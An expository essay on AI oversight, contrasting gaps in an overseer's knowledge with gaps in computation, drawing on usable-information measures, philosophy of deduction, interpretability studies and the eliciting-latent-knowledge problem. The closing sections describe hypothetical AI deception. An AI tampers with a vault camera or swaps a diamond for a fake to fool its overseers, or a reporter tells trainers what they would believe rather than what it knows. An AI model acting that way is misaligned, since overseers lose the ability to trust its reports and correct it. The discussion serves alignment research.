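Overseers often want to predict something, such as whether a batch will fail, and need to know how much a given record helps. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure this with predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information. The letter $\mathcal{V}$ stands for the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule $f$ takes the evidence $x$ and assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes $y$. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty under the best available rule:

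$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[x](y)}\right]$$

The symbol "inf" means the lowest value that rules in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach or approach, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over cases. A rule that gives the true outcome a probability of 1 has no penalty, while a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and 1/4 costs two. The $\mathcal{V}$-information is the amount by which the evidence reduces the penalty, where $\varnothing$ stands for having no evidence:

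$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Take a cold store that sounds an alarm if at least two of its three sensors trip. Each sensor has an even chance of tripping, independently of the others, so without evidence the uncertainty about the alarm is 1 bit. An observer who can use all three sensor records can predict the alarm perfectly, which makes their information worth 1 bit. An overseer in a hurry may have time only for rules that use a single record. One sensor agrees with the alarm three times out of four, so the best such rule gives that outcome a probability of 3/4. The remaining penalty is

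$$\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 \approx 0.81,$$

and the $\mathcal{V}$-information is only about 0.19 bits.

Now suppose an assistant counts the tripped sensors and gives the overseer the total. A rule that uses this one number predicts the alarm perfectly, so the $\mathcal{V}$-information rises to 1 bit, although the total was already implicit in the records. Shannon information cannot rise in this way, by a theorem called the data processing inequality, because Shannon's measure assumes the observer can do any computation. $\mathcal{V}$-information includes only what the observer can extract with the computation within their reach, so work that somebody else does can add to it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message encrypted with RSA. Decrypting it adds no Shannon information, but raises a reader's usable information from almost nothing to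 whatever the plain text reveals.

Usable information also depends on the direction of the prediction, whereas Shannon's mutual information is the same in both directions. Two large primes can carry full usable information about their product, while the product carries almost none about the primes, because factoring is much harder than multiplying.

Xu and colleagues can estimate $\mathcal{V}$-information from examples. For many kinds of rules, their margin of error roughly halves when the number of examples quadruples. To measure how much an AI's reports reveal about contamination, an overseer would also need examples, in this case batches that someone has established to be contaminated or clean.

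The result also depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every fast program, it contains one with the secret decryption key written into it, even if nobody could ever find that program. Anthropic and OpenAI note that the weaknesses they found had always existed, so under this choice the affected ciphertexts may always have carried more "usable" information than any overseer could have used. The measure also gives the same 0.19 bits for an overseer locked out of two of the three sensor records as for one short of time.

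### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, criticize $\mathcal{V}$-information for limiting the time it takes to use a prediction rule but not the time it takes to find one. They also want to separate what an observer can learn from data, such as a pattern, from what remains unpredictable. Their method is to look for the shortest description of the data that has two parts, a program that predicts the data and the extra bits needed to record what the program leaves uncertain. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, the best program is

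$$P^* = \underset{P \text{ runs within } T}{\arg\min}\;\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\},$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and $P(X)$ is the probability it gives to the data. Epiplexity is the length of this best program, and time-bounded entropy is the part that remains:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\big].$$

For example, an observer might have a log of 1,000 test results, 100 of them positive, and three possible programs. The program lengths are made up.

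| Program | Length in bits | Extra bits to record the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every result as a fair coin toss | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Gives every result a 10% chance of being positive | 60 | 469 | 529 |
| Works out every result with a slow simulation | 200 | 0 | 200 |

An observer without time to run the simulation would choose the second program, so for that observer the log has an epiplexity of 60 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 469 bits. For an observer who can run the simulation, the same log has an epiplexity of 200 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 0, because the simulation reproduces the parts that look random to the first observer.

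Pseudorandom strings are an extreme case. If a secure generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy (the part that looks random to them) is nearly a million bits, while its epiplexity (the structure they can learn from it) is close to a small constant.

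Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. A network's loss is the average number of bits it needs to record each new token (a small piece of data, such as a character), and it falls as the network learns. The simpler estimate adds up how far the loss stood above its final level throughout training. If the loss is 5 bits per token for the first thousand tokens, then 3, 2.2 and 2 for the next three thousands, and 2 is the final level, the estimate is

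$$1{,}000 \times (3 + 1 + 0.2 + 0) = 4{,}200 \text{ bits}.$$

Random data gives an estimate near zero because the loss never falls. Very simple data also gives a low estimate because the loss drops almost at once and then stays flat.

This estimate is rough, and it does not guarantee an upper limit on the program's length or that the program runs within the time limit. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data that the first one generates, and adds up how much their predictions differ during training. It typically takes two to ten times as long and gives figures several times smaller, although the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order. Both methods count training time, which partly addresses the complaint about $\mathcal{V}$-information. The formal definition addresses it less well, because a program with a 2,000-bit decryption key written into it is still short.

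One experiment used a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Networks were given a starting row and had to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, they soon predicted it perfectly, and both measures were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the final row was in effect entirely random for them. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. In all three cases the starting row completely determines the final one, so there is no uncertainty by Shannon's measure. An overseer who saw only that a network's predictions were no better than chance could easily but wrongly conclude that some fact was missing from its input.

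### Where AlphaZero's information came from

AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training method is also short. Yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its moves. Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in those parameters came from.

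In Shannon's theory, applying a fixed procedure to the rules of a game cannot add information, so the theory does not account well for what AlphaZero learns in training. Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem. It measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program containing the rules, the training method and a random seed would eventually output all of AlphaZero's parameters, so by this measure they contain very little information.

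The puzzle goes away if the player has limited time. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. A player who has to move within minutes cannot run that program and needs shortcuts, such as how much a knight is worth in a given position or which openings lead to trouble. These shortcuts take far more space to write down than the rules. The computation in training produced them, and in that sense it created information that a player with limited time can use. This explains the puzzle but does not measure the information, since the number of parameters can greatly overstate how much a network has learned.

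AlphaZero's advantage over an overseer who knows the rules of chess but not the shortcuts would be zero by Shannon's measure and large by epiplexity. But higher epiplexity does not always mean a more capable AI. When Finzi and colleagues had networks predict rule 54 over 64 updates, those with less computing power learned increasingly elaborate patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, networks that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, probably because they had learned simply to apply the rule repeatedly. Epiplexity then dropped sharply, so an AI with enough computing power may need to know less.

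### True and false reports

None of these measures depends on whether a message is true. In the earlier drug example, 90% of batches are safe, and the AI reports every safe batch as safe and admits 80% of contaminations. The overseer's uncertainty about a batch is 0.47 bits before the report, and the report removes about 0.33 bits on average. An AI that always told the truth would remove all 0.47 bits. An AI that always lied, calling every safe batch contaminated and every contaminated batch safe, would also remove all 0.47 bits for an overseer who knew this and could reverse each report, but an overseer who didn't know it would get every batch wrong.

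$\mathcal{V}$-information gives the same figures, as long as the overseer is able to reverse a report. Like Shannon information, it is an average over many cases in which someone knows both the report and the facts, so it cannot show whether today's report is false. The 1985 definition of knowledge is of little use here, because it concerns objects that both parties have, and only the AI saw the instrument. It does imply that an AI that always writes "0.02" conveys no knowledge, since the overseer could have written that without help.

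Epiplexity has even less to do with whether data are true. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures the amount of structure in data "irrespective of its content". Invented laboratory records could score higher than genuine ones if their inventor followed an elaborate pattern. Comparing the epiplexity of the same records for an AI and its overseer would show which could learn more from the records, but not whether either would learn anything about the drugs.

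Encrypting a revealed message again has the same limit as checking a signature, since it confirms only which words the AI sent.

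## Whether missing knowledge and missing computation can be told apart

Usable information does not distinguish an overseer who lacks the time to read two of the cold store's three sensor records from one who lacks permission to open them. The two need different help, and a simple way to tell them apart requires fixing the question and the evidence base in advance.

Let $E$ be the set of possible worlds that fit everything in the evidence base, and let $q(w)$ be the right answer to the question in world $w$. The evidence settles the question if the answer is the same in all of these worlds:

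$$q(w) = q(w') \quad \text{for all } w, w' \in E.$$

The gap is computational if the evidence determines the answer but the overseer still cannot work it out, and informational if the evidence does not determine the answer.

Suppose the first two sensors tripped and the third did not. An overseer who has all three records but hasn't read them has evidence that fits only one world, in which the alarm sounded. An overseer who has only the first record has evidence that fits four worlds, and the alarm sounded in three of them. Studying that record for longer would not rule out the world in which the alarm did not sound.

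The case for drawing the line here is strong. Neither extra computing time nor a cleverer overseer changes $E$, so the line does not move as AI systems and their overseers improve. Every gap falls on exactly one side. The line also fits the two-worlds argument about the drug batch, which works only because the overseer's evidence is consistent with both worlds.

But this clear-cut account depends on three assumptions, each doubtful in some cases: that it is clear what the evidence base contains, that evidence either settles a question or doesn't, and that the overseer and the AI mean the same thing by the question.

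### The scandal of deduction

An overseer who accepts the rules of arithmetic already has evidence that settles whether 8,633 is prime. So on the sharp account, an AI that reveals the factors 89 and 97 supplies no missing information, even though the overseer learns something.

Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to measure the information in a sentence. In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed the measure

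$$\text{inf}(s) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p(s)},$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of possible worlds in which the sentence $s$ is true. If eight batches are equally likely to be the contaminated one, "it is batch 5" carries 3 bits. A logical truth holds in every world, so it carries none. Nor does the step from premises to conclusion in a valid argument, because the sentence "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is true in every world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result. They allowed that a logical truth might still carry a lot of information in another sense, perhaps a psychological one that differs from person to person.

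In a 1973 passage quoted in *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008), the logician Jaakko Hintikka called it a scandal and asked what point logic and mathematics could have if they gave nobody new information. His answer, outlined in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, is that a statement does not always show directly which possibilities it excludes. Some possibilities only appear open, and it takes reasoning to rule them out. Surface information takes these apparent possibilities into account, while depth information leaves them out. Similarly, an overseer who has not yet done the division can't tell whether 8,633 is prime or composite. The factors show that it is composite, which increases surface information but leaves depth information unchanged.

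The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hintikka's attempt to turn this idea into a working measure as heroic but unsuccessful. D'Agostino and Floridi object that it covers only some deductions and treats all reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" as trivial. But such reasoning can be very hard. If a computer checked an argument about 50 yes-or-no statements by going through every combination of true and false, it would have about $10^{15}$ combinations to check, which would take about 36 years at a million a second. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but no known method is feasible in every case.

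D'Agostino and Floridi therefore sort deductions by depth. Suppose an inspector knows that either the solvent or the container was dirty, that a dirty solvent ruins the batch, and that a dirty container does too. The inspector can conclude that the batch is ruined only by supposing first that the solvent was dirty and then that it was clean, without knowing which is true. They call such suppositions virtual information, because the premises do not contain them. A computer can check reasoning that needs no virtual information in time proportional to the square of its length. Each extra layer of suppositions within suppositions makes checking slower, and with no limit on the layers, the method covers all reasoning with "and", "or" and "not".

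The difficulty lies in what it means for evidence to settle a question. On the sharp account, evidence settles a question if an overseer who saw all its consequences could answer it. Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience, and nobody has it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but could not so easily name the prime factors of 1,591, even though the two answers have the same content. It is hard to say whether these people know the factors.

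The paper suggests asking which families of questions a person can answer in a reasonable time, instead of which single facts they know. Someone can have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring, which resolves the puzzle about 1,591. Using families also improves the description of a computational gap, because any single yes-or-no question is answered correctly and immediately by either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no". A question is therefore hard to compute only as a member of a family that one method has to answer.

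A defender of the sharp line can accept all of this and treat the logically omniscient overseer as a standard of comparison that no real overseer has to meet. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) describes deduction as informative but non-empirical, and the defender needs little more than that. Learning the factors of 8,633 gives the overseer new information, but not about anything it failed to observe.

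### Neptune and a tablet in a glass of water

The rules of arithmetic leave no doubt about 8,633, but evidence about the physical world rarely rules out every alternative. The discovery of Neptune shows how far calculation can replace observation and what such a calculation relies on.

According to NASA, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently used Newton's law of gravitation to calculate where a more distant planet would have to be to cause the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. The position of that planet, Neptune, was a latent variable for them, meaning a fact that a party cannot observe directly and can at best infer. In 1846 Galle pointed the Berlin Observatory's telescope at the place Le Verrier had calculated. Scientific American reports that Galle read out the positions of the stars he saw while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a map, until d'Arrest called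 out that one was not on it.

The gap between Le Verrier and an astronomer who had the same records of Uranus but had not done the calculation looks computational, but those records settle where Neptune is only if Newton's law is part of the evidence base. Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to irregularities in Mercury's orbit and predicted a planet closer to the Sun. No such planet exists, and nothing in the two calculations showed which prediction would fail. Mercury's irregularities arise because Newton's law is slightly inaccurate so near the Sun, as Albert Einstein showed in 1915 with general relativity.

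One fix is to say that evidence settles a question when it makes one answer probable enough. In the earlier drug example, a report from an AI that admits 80% of contaminations raises the probability that a batch is safe to about 98%. That settles the question for an overseer who requires 95% but not for one who requires 99%. The line between missing knowledge and missing computation then depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

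Splitting the overseer's error into two parts avoids the threshold. If $p$ is the probability of contamination that an overseer with unlimited time would work out from the evidence, and $r$ is the probability that the actual overseer gives, the expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$. When $p$ is 20% and a hurried overseer says 50%, the penalty is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. More computing time can remove the 0.09, but only more facts can remove the 0.16. The same question can therefore have both gaps at once, in proportions that can be calculated. The calculation still depends on what the overseer assumes at the start, such as Newton's law or the usual rate of contamination.

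Observation can also replace calculation. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a new tablet dissolves within 30 minutes. The tablet's exact composition and the laws of physics may well determine the answer, but nobody could carry out the calculation molecule by molecule. The inspector can instead put the tablet in a glass of water and watch it for half an hour. On the sharp account, the inspector's gap is computational, even though the sensible way to close it is by observation. AlphaFold similarly uses learned patterns in place of a long simulation.

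### What an overseer already has

Other hard cases depend on what the evidence base contains. Suppose an AI learned about a dangerous drug interaction from a single page among a hundred billion words of public text, much less than developers use to train a large model. An overseer who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 2,300 years to read it all. It is unclear whether the overseer "can" look up this page, and so whether it belongs to the evidence base. The gap is computational if the page does belong, because the overseer then needs only time, and informational otherwise.

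This ambiguity affects the argument by Lechner and colleagues that an AI's advantage probably lies more in learned facts than in computation. If the evidence base included the whole library, much of what an AI learns from public text would count as a computational advantage instead.

In this case, the same remedy works whether we call the gap missing knowledge or missing computation: the AI can name the page. The overseer can then find it in a minute. Like the factors of 8,633, the reference is hard to find but easy to check. Without the AI's help, an alphabetical index would work nearly as well, since an overseer can find one entry among a billion in about 30 lookups by repeatedly halving the range. But a page shows only what somebody wrote, and no single page can show that the literature contains no report of an interaction.

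Whether a gap is informational or computational can depend on whether the evidence still exists. An inspector who has handled tens of thousands of tablets over thirty years may see at a glance that one is defective, without being able to explain why or remember the tablets that taught her. If the factory kept all those tablets with their test results, another person with unlimited time could learn the same pattern, so the gap between them would be computational. If the factory threw them away, the gap is informational, even though the inspector's skill is the same.

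The added-fact test also works poorly here. The inspector can state what she has learned if it comes down to a rule such as "the coating turns grey", but she may not be able to if she responds to a slight combination of colour, shine and texture. The overseer can still test her by having her judge whether each of 20 tablets is defective. Someone guessing, with an even chance of being right each time, would get at least 18 right about once in 5,000 attempts, so such a score is good evidence of skill with tablets like the ones in the test, even though the test doesn't reveal any of the forgotten examples.

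In the drone case, the operator cannot interpret the LiDAR scan, even though nobody discarded or hid any data. Friedl and colleagues represent observations as arrows leading into a decision, so Galle's telescope adds an arrow. The drone has no arrow that the operator lacks, and the actual shapes of the objects are latent for both.

"Interpreting" the scan involves several different things. Locating the points is computational, because a person who knows the data format could work out every position by hand, given enough time. For example, a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled to something 30 metres away and back. An operator who does not know which column contains the return times lacks a fact that one line of documentation would supply. Recognizing a cluster of points as a parked van takes experience of how vans look to this kind of sensor, which raises the same issue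 as the inspector's tablets. No pulse reached the far side of the van, so the AI's estimate of the van's depth goes beyond what the scan alone can establish.

So it matters whether the evidence base contains only a signal or also what is needed to read it. Software that displays the points as a picture may be all the operator needs, even though it adds no observation of the van.

### Complete access to the weights

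Suppose a drug manufacturer gives the overseer the AI's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. With unlimited computing time, the overseer could reproduce every output and intermediate quantity for any input. The overseer might still not know which of these quantities represents contamination.

Part of this problem is a lack of ordinary facts. Two internal quantities might both rise whenever the reading goes above 0.05 but behave differently on a few unusual readings. The overseer can find those readings by running the network. But to learn which quantity tracks contamination more closely, the overseer also needs to know which of them came from contaminated batches, and the weights do not contain that information.

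Another part remains even when no fact about the world is missing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can do this in several ways. For example, they can check that at least one input is 1 and that the two are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network had two inner layers of three units each, small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively for which method it used and where.

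In one network, 85 different parts each computed XOR perfectly when run alone. Each part's units could be consistently read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. A second approach started from two candidate methods for computing XOR and looked for internal quantities that behaved like their steps. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

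Larger networks generally had more explanations. When the inner layers went from two units to five, the median number found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to larger ones. They also note that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it.

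A stricter test is to interfere with the calculation. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces an internal quantity with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that passing this test is not enough by itself to confirm the explanation. The test needs a map that translates the network's internal quantities into the steps of the explanation. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network passes for any method that gives the same outputs as the network. In one experiment, untrained language models with random weights passed perfectly for a method of working out who receives an object in a sentence.

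The problem does not arise if the map must be linear, which roughly means it can only rescale the internal quantities and add them. But there is growing evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so a map's simplicity probably reflects something about the network. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

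The sharp account does not apply here because it needs a function $q$ that gives the right answer in every possible world. "Which quantity stands for contamination?" does not define such a function until someone says what "stands for" means, and the weights do not determine that choice. The overseer might say that a quantity stands for contamination if it can be read off with a linear map, follows actual contamination, and makes the AI hold the batch when it rises. The question then has a definite answer, or several if more than one quantity qualifies, and the distinction between missing knowledge and missing computation applies again.

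### Whether there is also a gap in concepts

People who hold that the line is sharp can reply that most of these cases are only underspecified. Once someone decides whether the library, the tablet archive and the data format belong to the evidence base, each case falls on one side or divides into parts that do. They can also point to cases where no amount of computing would help the overseer. One is when someone has wiped the instrument's log and destroyed the last sample, and no other trace remains. Another is a ciphertext from a one-time pad without the key.

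The rival view is that the gaps differ only in degree and in the effort needed to close them. No overseer has unlimited time, and "everything they can look up" already depends on how much effort a lookup may take. To find out whether a batch is contaminated, an inspector might open a log in two minutes, retest a sample in a day or search ten years of maintenance records in a month. On this view, sorting these routes into observation and computation is pointless, because all that matters is which one works with the least effort. The layers of suppositions that D'Agostino and Floridi describe support this view, because they form a gradual scale from what is obvious to what is out of reach.

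This is a good description of most everyday oversight, where every route to an answer takes a finite amount of resources. It is less convincing about the wiped log, because no amount of resources can recover the reading once the last trace is gone. That change is abrupt, rather than the end of a gradual rise in difficulty as the traces disappear.

Others think the distinction is real but incomplete. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that people might have full access to a superintelligent agent's reasoning and still be unable to follow it. Friedl and colleagues leave open a related problem they call ontology mismatch. Their proofs assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They ask what it would mean, without that assumption, to honestly answer a question about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model of the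 world. The problem matters for training an honest AI, but it also arises between people.

Suppose a pharmacist in 1800 could ask a modern AI whether bad air had spoiled a medicine. The AI knows that bacteria carried on dust in the air spoiled it. Answering "yes" would support a false theory, but "no" might lead the pharmacist to leave the jar open. The pharmacist needs the concept of a microorganism, which would take a microscope, a series of demonstrations and some weeks of study to learn. More time to think about bad air would not provide that concept, and neither would a single fact, such as the number of bacteria per millilitre.

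The pharmacist's gap therefore consists of many missing facts and the time needed to absorb them, which weakens the case for a separate category. It is less clear that every concept an AI might use can be broken down this way. People can perhaps follow any calculation one step at a time, but someone who checked a million steps might be certain that the conclusion was correct without understanding what it was about.

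The sharp distinction between missing knowledge and missing computation works well when the question and the evidence are fully specified. Before that point, an overseer may lack the concepts needed to ask the right question. This gap should have its own name because neither a faster computer nor a better log is likely to reveal it.

### Choosing a remedy when the label is unclear

An overseer can sometimes close a computational gap without more computation, as the tablet in the glass of water shows. An overseer who cannot classify a gap can still test what closes it. Suppose a group of inspectors judges 100 old batches whose contamination is now known, and gets 60 right. With ten times as long to think, they get 62 right. With the instrument logs but no extra time, they get 91 right. They should ask for the logs, however the gap is classified.

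The trial has to include a condition with both kinds of help together. If the logs are thousands of pages long, the inspectors might get 61 right with the logs alone, 62 with extra time alone, and 95 with both. Testing each kind of help separately would suggest that neither works. Such combined gaps may become common. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) predicts that superhuman AI systems will be ahead of people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge all at once.

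Public policy has tended to focus on access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure can in principle end a company's secrecy but does not close the gap between what an AI can do and what its overseers can assess. It contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, whereas overseers have nothing comparable to count in an AI's thinking.

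The same difficulty arises in lawsuits. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that AI companies have over people seeking evidence from them, including access to the model, data and documentation, expertise, computing power and software tools. According to the paper, disputes have mostly centred on access to models and, increasingly, to data. A rejected job applicant might persuade a court to order the release of a hiring model's weights but be unable to afford the computers to run it or an expert to examine it. The computers would not help an applicant who had the model but could not see the other applications it had ranked.

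## Eliciting latent knowledge

A rejected applicant who obtained a hiring model, the other applications and enough computing power would still have to find out what the model had learned about applicants. The easiest way would be to ask it, but that would work only if its developers had trained it to report what it has learned, including on questions whose answers they cannot check.

In 2020 Paul Christiano, who had helped propose debate, explained why such training is hard by distinguishing accessible from inaccessible information. A fact is accessible if someone can check it directly, using other accessible facts. It is also accessible by transfer if the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly also gets this fact right. For example, a model that learned to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly.

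Some information is inaccessible to overseers. People can check what someone says but not what she is thinking, and they can read a bank statement without being sure how much money they really have. They will learn tomorrow whether a machine has broken down, but they may have no way to see whether one of its parts is already damaged. Transfer from questions people can check to questions they cannot is also less useful than it sounds, because they cannot tell whether it worked.

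A model can learn inaccessible facts because they help it predict accessible ones. To predict what Alice will say, it probably has to represent something about what she is thinking. But developers can reward it only for predicting her words correctly and for making plausible, consistent claims about her thoughts. The model can earn the full reward by giving whichever answers about her thoughts the trainer will like best. A weak model might misjudge which answers those are, and do better by reporting what it has learned. A model that can predict its trainers' preferences well avoids this mistake, so the problem gets worse as models improve.

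Christiano doubted that either debate or amplification would be enough to solve this. In amplification, a person and several AI assistants split a question into easier parts, and developers train a model on the combined answers. Both methods can help when the AI is only faster or larger than its overseers. But a method that builds its answers from arguments may never produce knowledge like the tablet inspector's, which is supported only by a record of good judgements.

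### Searching for an AI or designing one

Alex Flint, in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), imagined a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. A network learns from a few hundred days of observations to predict where the planets will appear, and astronomers also want it to explain why the planets move as they do. The astronomers can reward an explanation for being short and plausible, but they can't reward it for being true because they don't know the law of gravity.

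Flint blamed the practice of building such systems by searching through a vast number of possible networks for one that scores well. In this process, one part generates candidates and another returns only a score for each. Flint proposed looking inside the network or designing more of the system from principles that people understand.

Christiano replied that in AI, design has so far done much worse than search, although AI systems may one day be good designers themselves. A commenter who worked on hand-written learning programs made the more basic objection that people may understand every line of code that controls how such a program learns, but the program changes when it reads a book, and they then face the same problem with whatever it has learned.

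Another commenter doubted that the network would have discovered Newton's laws, since people could predict positions in the sky long before Newton. In that case the network would have no knowledge of gravity to elicit, and any law it stated would be made up. The astronomers could not easily distinguish this network from one that had learned the law but failed to state it.

### The guarded diamond

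*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and its standard example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for a person to operate. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the vault camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out a sequence of actions whose predicted video looks good.

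A sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can look as good on video as one that stops a thief. This problem is called sensor tampering. A search for action sequences that produce good-looking videos will find these if they exist, even if the AI has no wish to deceive.

More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues were not satisfied with this, partly because it may fail against sophisticated enough plans, and partly because people would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is meant to guard it. A person who visits the vault is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the AI could incapacitate the visitor and write the visitor's report.

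If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because someone will tamper with the camera, its calculations must account for the tampering. The proposal is therefore to add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

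To show how this can go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability depends on certain others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in the room, while the person's has a single variable for where the diamond is. An honest reporter, which they call the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and gives its location in the person's terms. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

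Suppose the predictor gives a 95% chance that a fake is on the pedestal, and a person who watched the video would give 1%. Asked whether the diamond is there, the honest reporter answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". In simpler cases their answers are the same:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
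| A thief took it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and put up a picture, which tore | A torn picture of the diamond | No | No |
| A thief swapped it for a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |
| Someone fed the camera a false picture but left the diamond | An empty pedestal | Yes | No |

If developers train on 1,000 cases like the first three, both reporters get all 1,000 right, so their answers give no basis for choosing between them. If a thief fooled the labellers in three of those cases, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, while the honest reporter matches 997. Christiano and colleagues think developers can keep such errors rare, for instance by penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong, and they regard the tie between the reporters as the more fundamental obstacle.

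"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests proposals in a game between a "builder", who suggests a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a possible world in which it fails. One plausible failure is enough to reject a method, so the counterexamples show that a method can fail but not how often it would.

### More time, better tools and AI help

A natural response is to train on harder cases. An operator could carry out a theft designed to fool other people and then label it correctly. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of three at random has a 3% chance of including that one. A reporter that imitates the observer will get most such cases wrong, which gives the honest reporter an advantage.

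But the operator and the observer differ only in what they have had time to think of. The operator could explain the trick, and the observer could check the explanation like any other certificate. A reporter with more computing power can do without the explanation by imitating a person who goes through all 100 weaknesses, and it will then match the operator's labels too. This reporter still fails when the AI exploits something no person knows about, such as a physical effect by which innocent-looking memory operations corrupt the camera's data.

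Giving the overseer more computing power does not help with such an effect either, and it can make matters worse. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 99% chance that the diamond is safe and a 1% chance that someone used one of the 100 known weaknesses to steal it unseen. After checking the actions for all 100 and finding nothing, the overseer is almost certain that the diamond is safe. But the diamond is gone, and the cause was not on the list, so the extra checking has only strengthened a false belief.

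The list might grow if AI assistants helped people to run experiments, form theories and understand the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate or amplification would make these assistants completely reliable, but still find a counterexample, because training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation people can follow. A future AlphaFold, for example, might take far less computation to train than a system that could explain why each protein folds as it does.

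"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls for a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the predictor, since developers who skipped a more expensive one would have an advantage. Within that budget, the predictor may stay ahead of everything people can learn with AI help. Training could then produce a reporter that imitates the best-informed people available and misses any tampering that they would miss.

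Another proposal, imitative generalization, tries to avoid the slow work of science. A computer searches for the change to people's model of the world that would let them predict the videos best, and people then adopt the new model. If the search is as efficient as ordinary training, people should end up with a model as good as the predictor's. But the best model may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the videos very well without knowing how to use it to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

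### When the AI's concepts are different

Friedl and colleagues leave open this problem, which Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch. Some mismatches would be easy to handle, such as the one between a variable for every point in the room and a single variable for the diamond's location. An AI might also predict events from principles about whole societies, without reference to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a mixture that matches no level of description people use, and they point to the many calculations inside large language models that nobody can yet interpret.

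"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares the task of matching a predictor's model to human concepts to receiving the program that runs our universe from the aliens who are simulating it. Discovering the program through science might have taken tens of thousands of years. Matching its parts to chairs and people might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. But being able to recognize the right match doesn't give us a procedure for training a reporter, and the paper seeks one that would work for any model the predictor might have.

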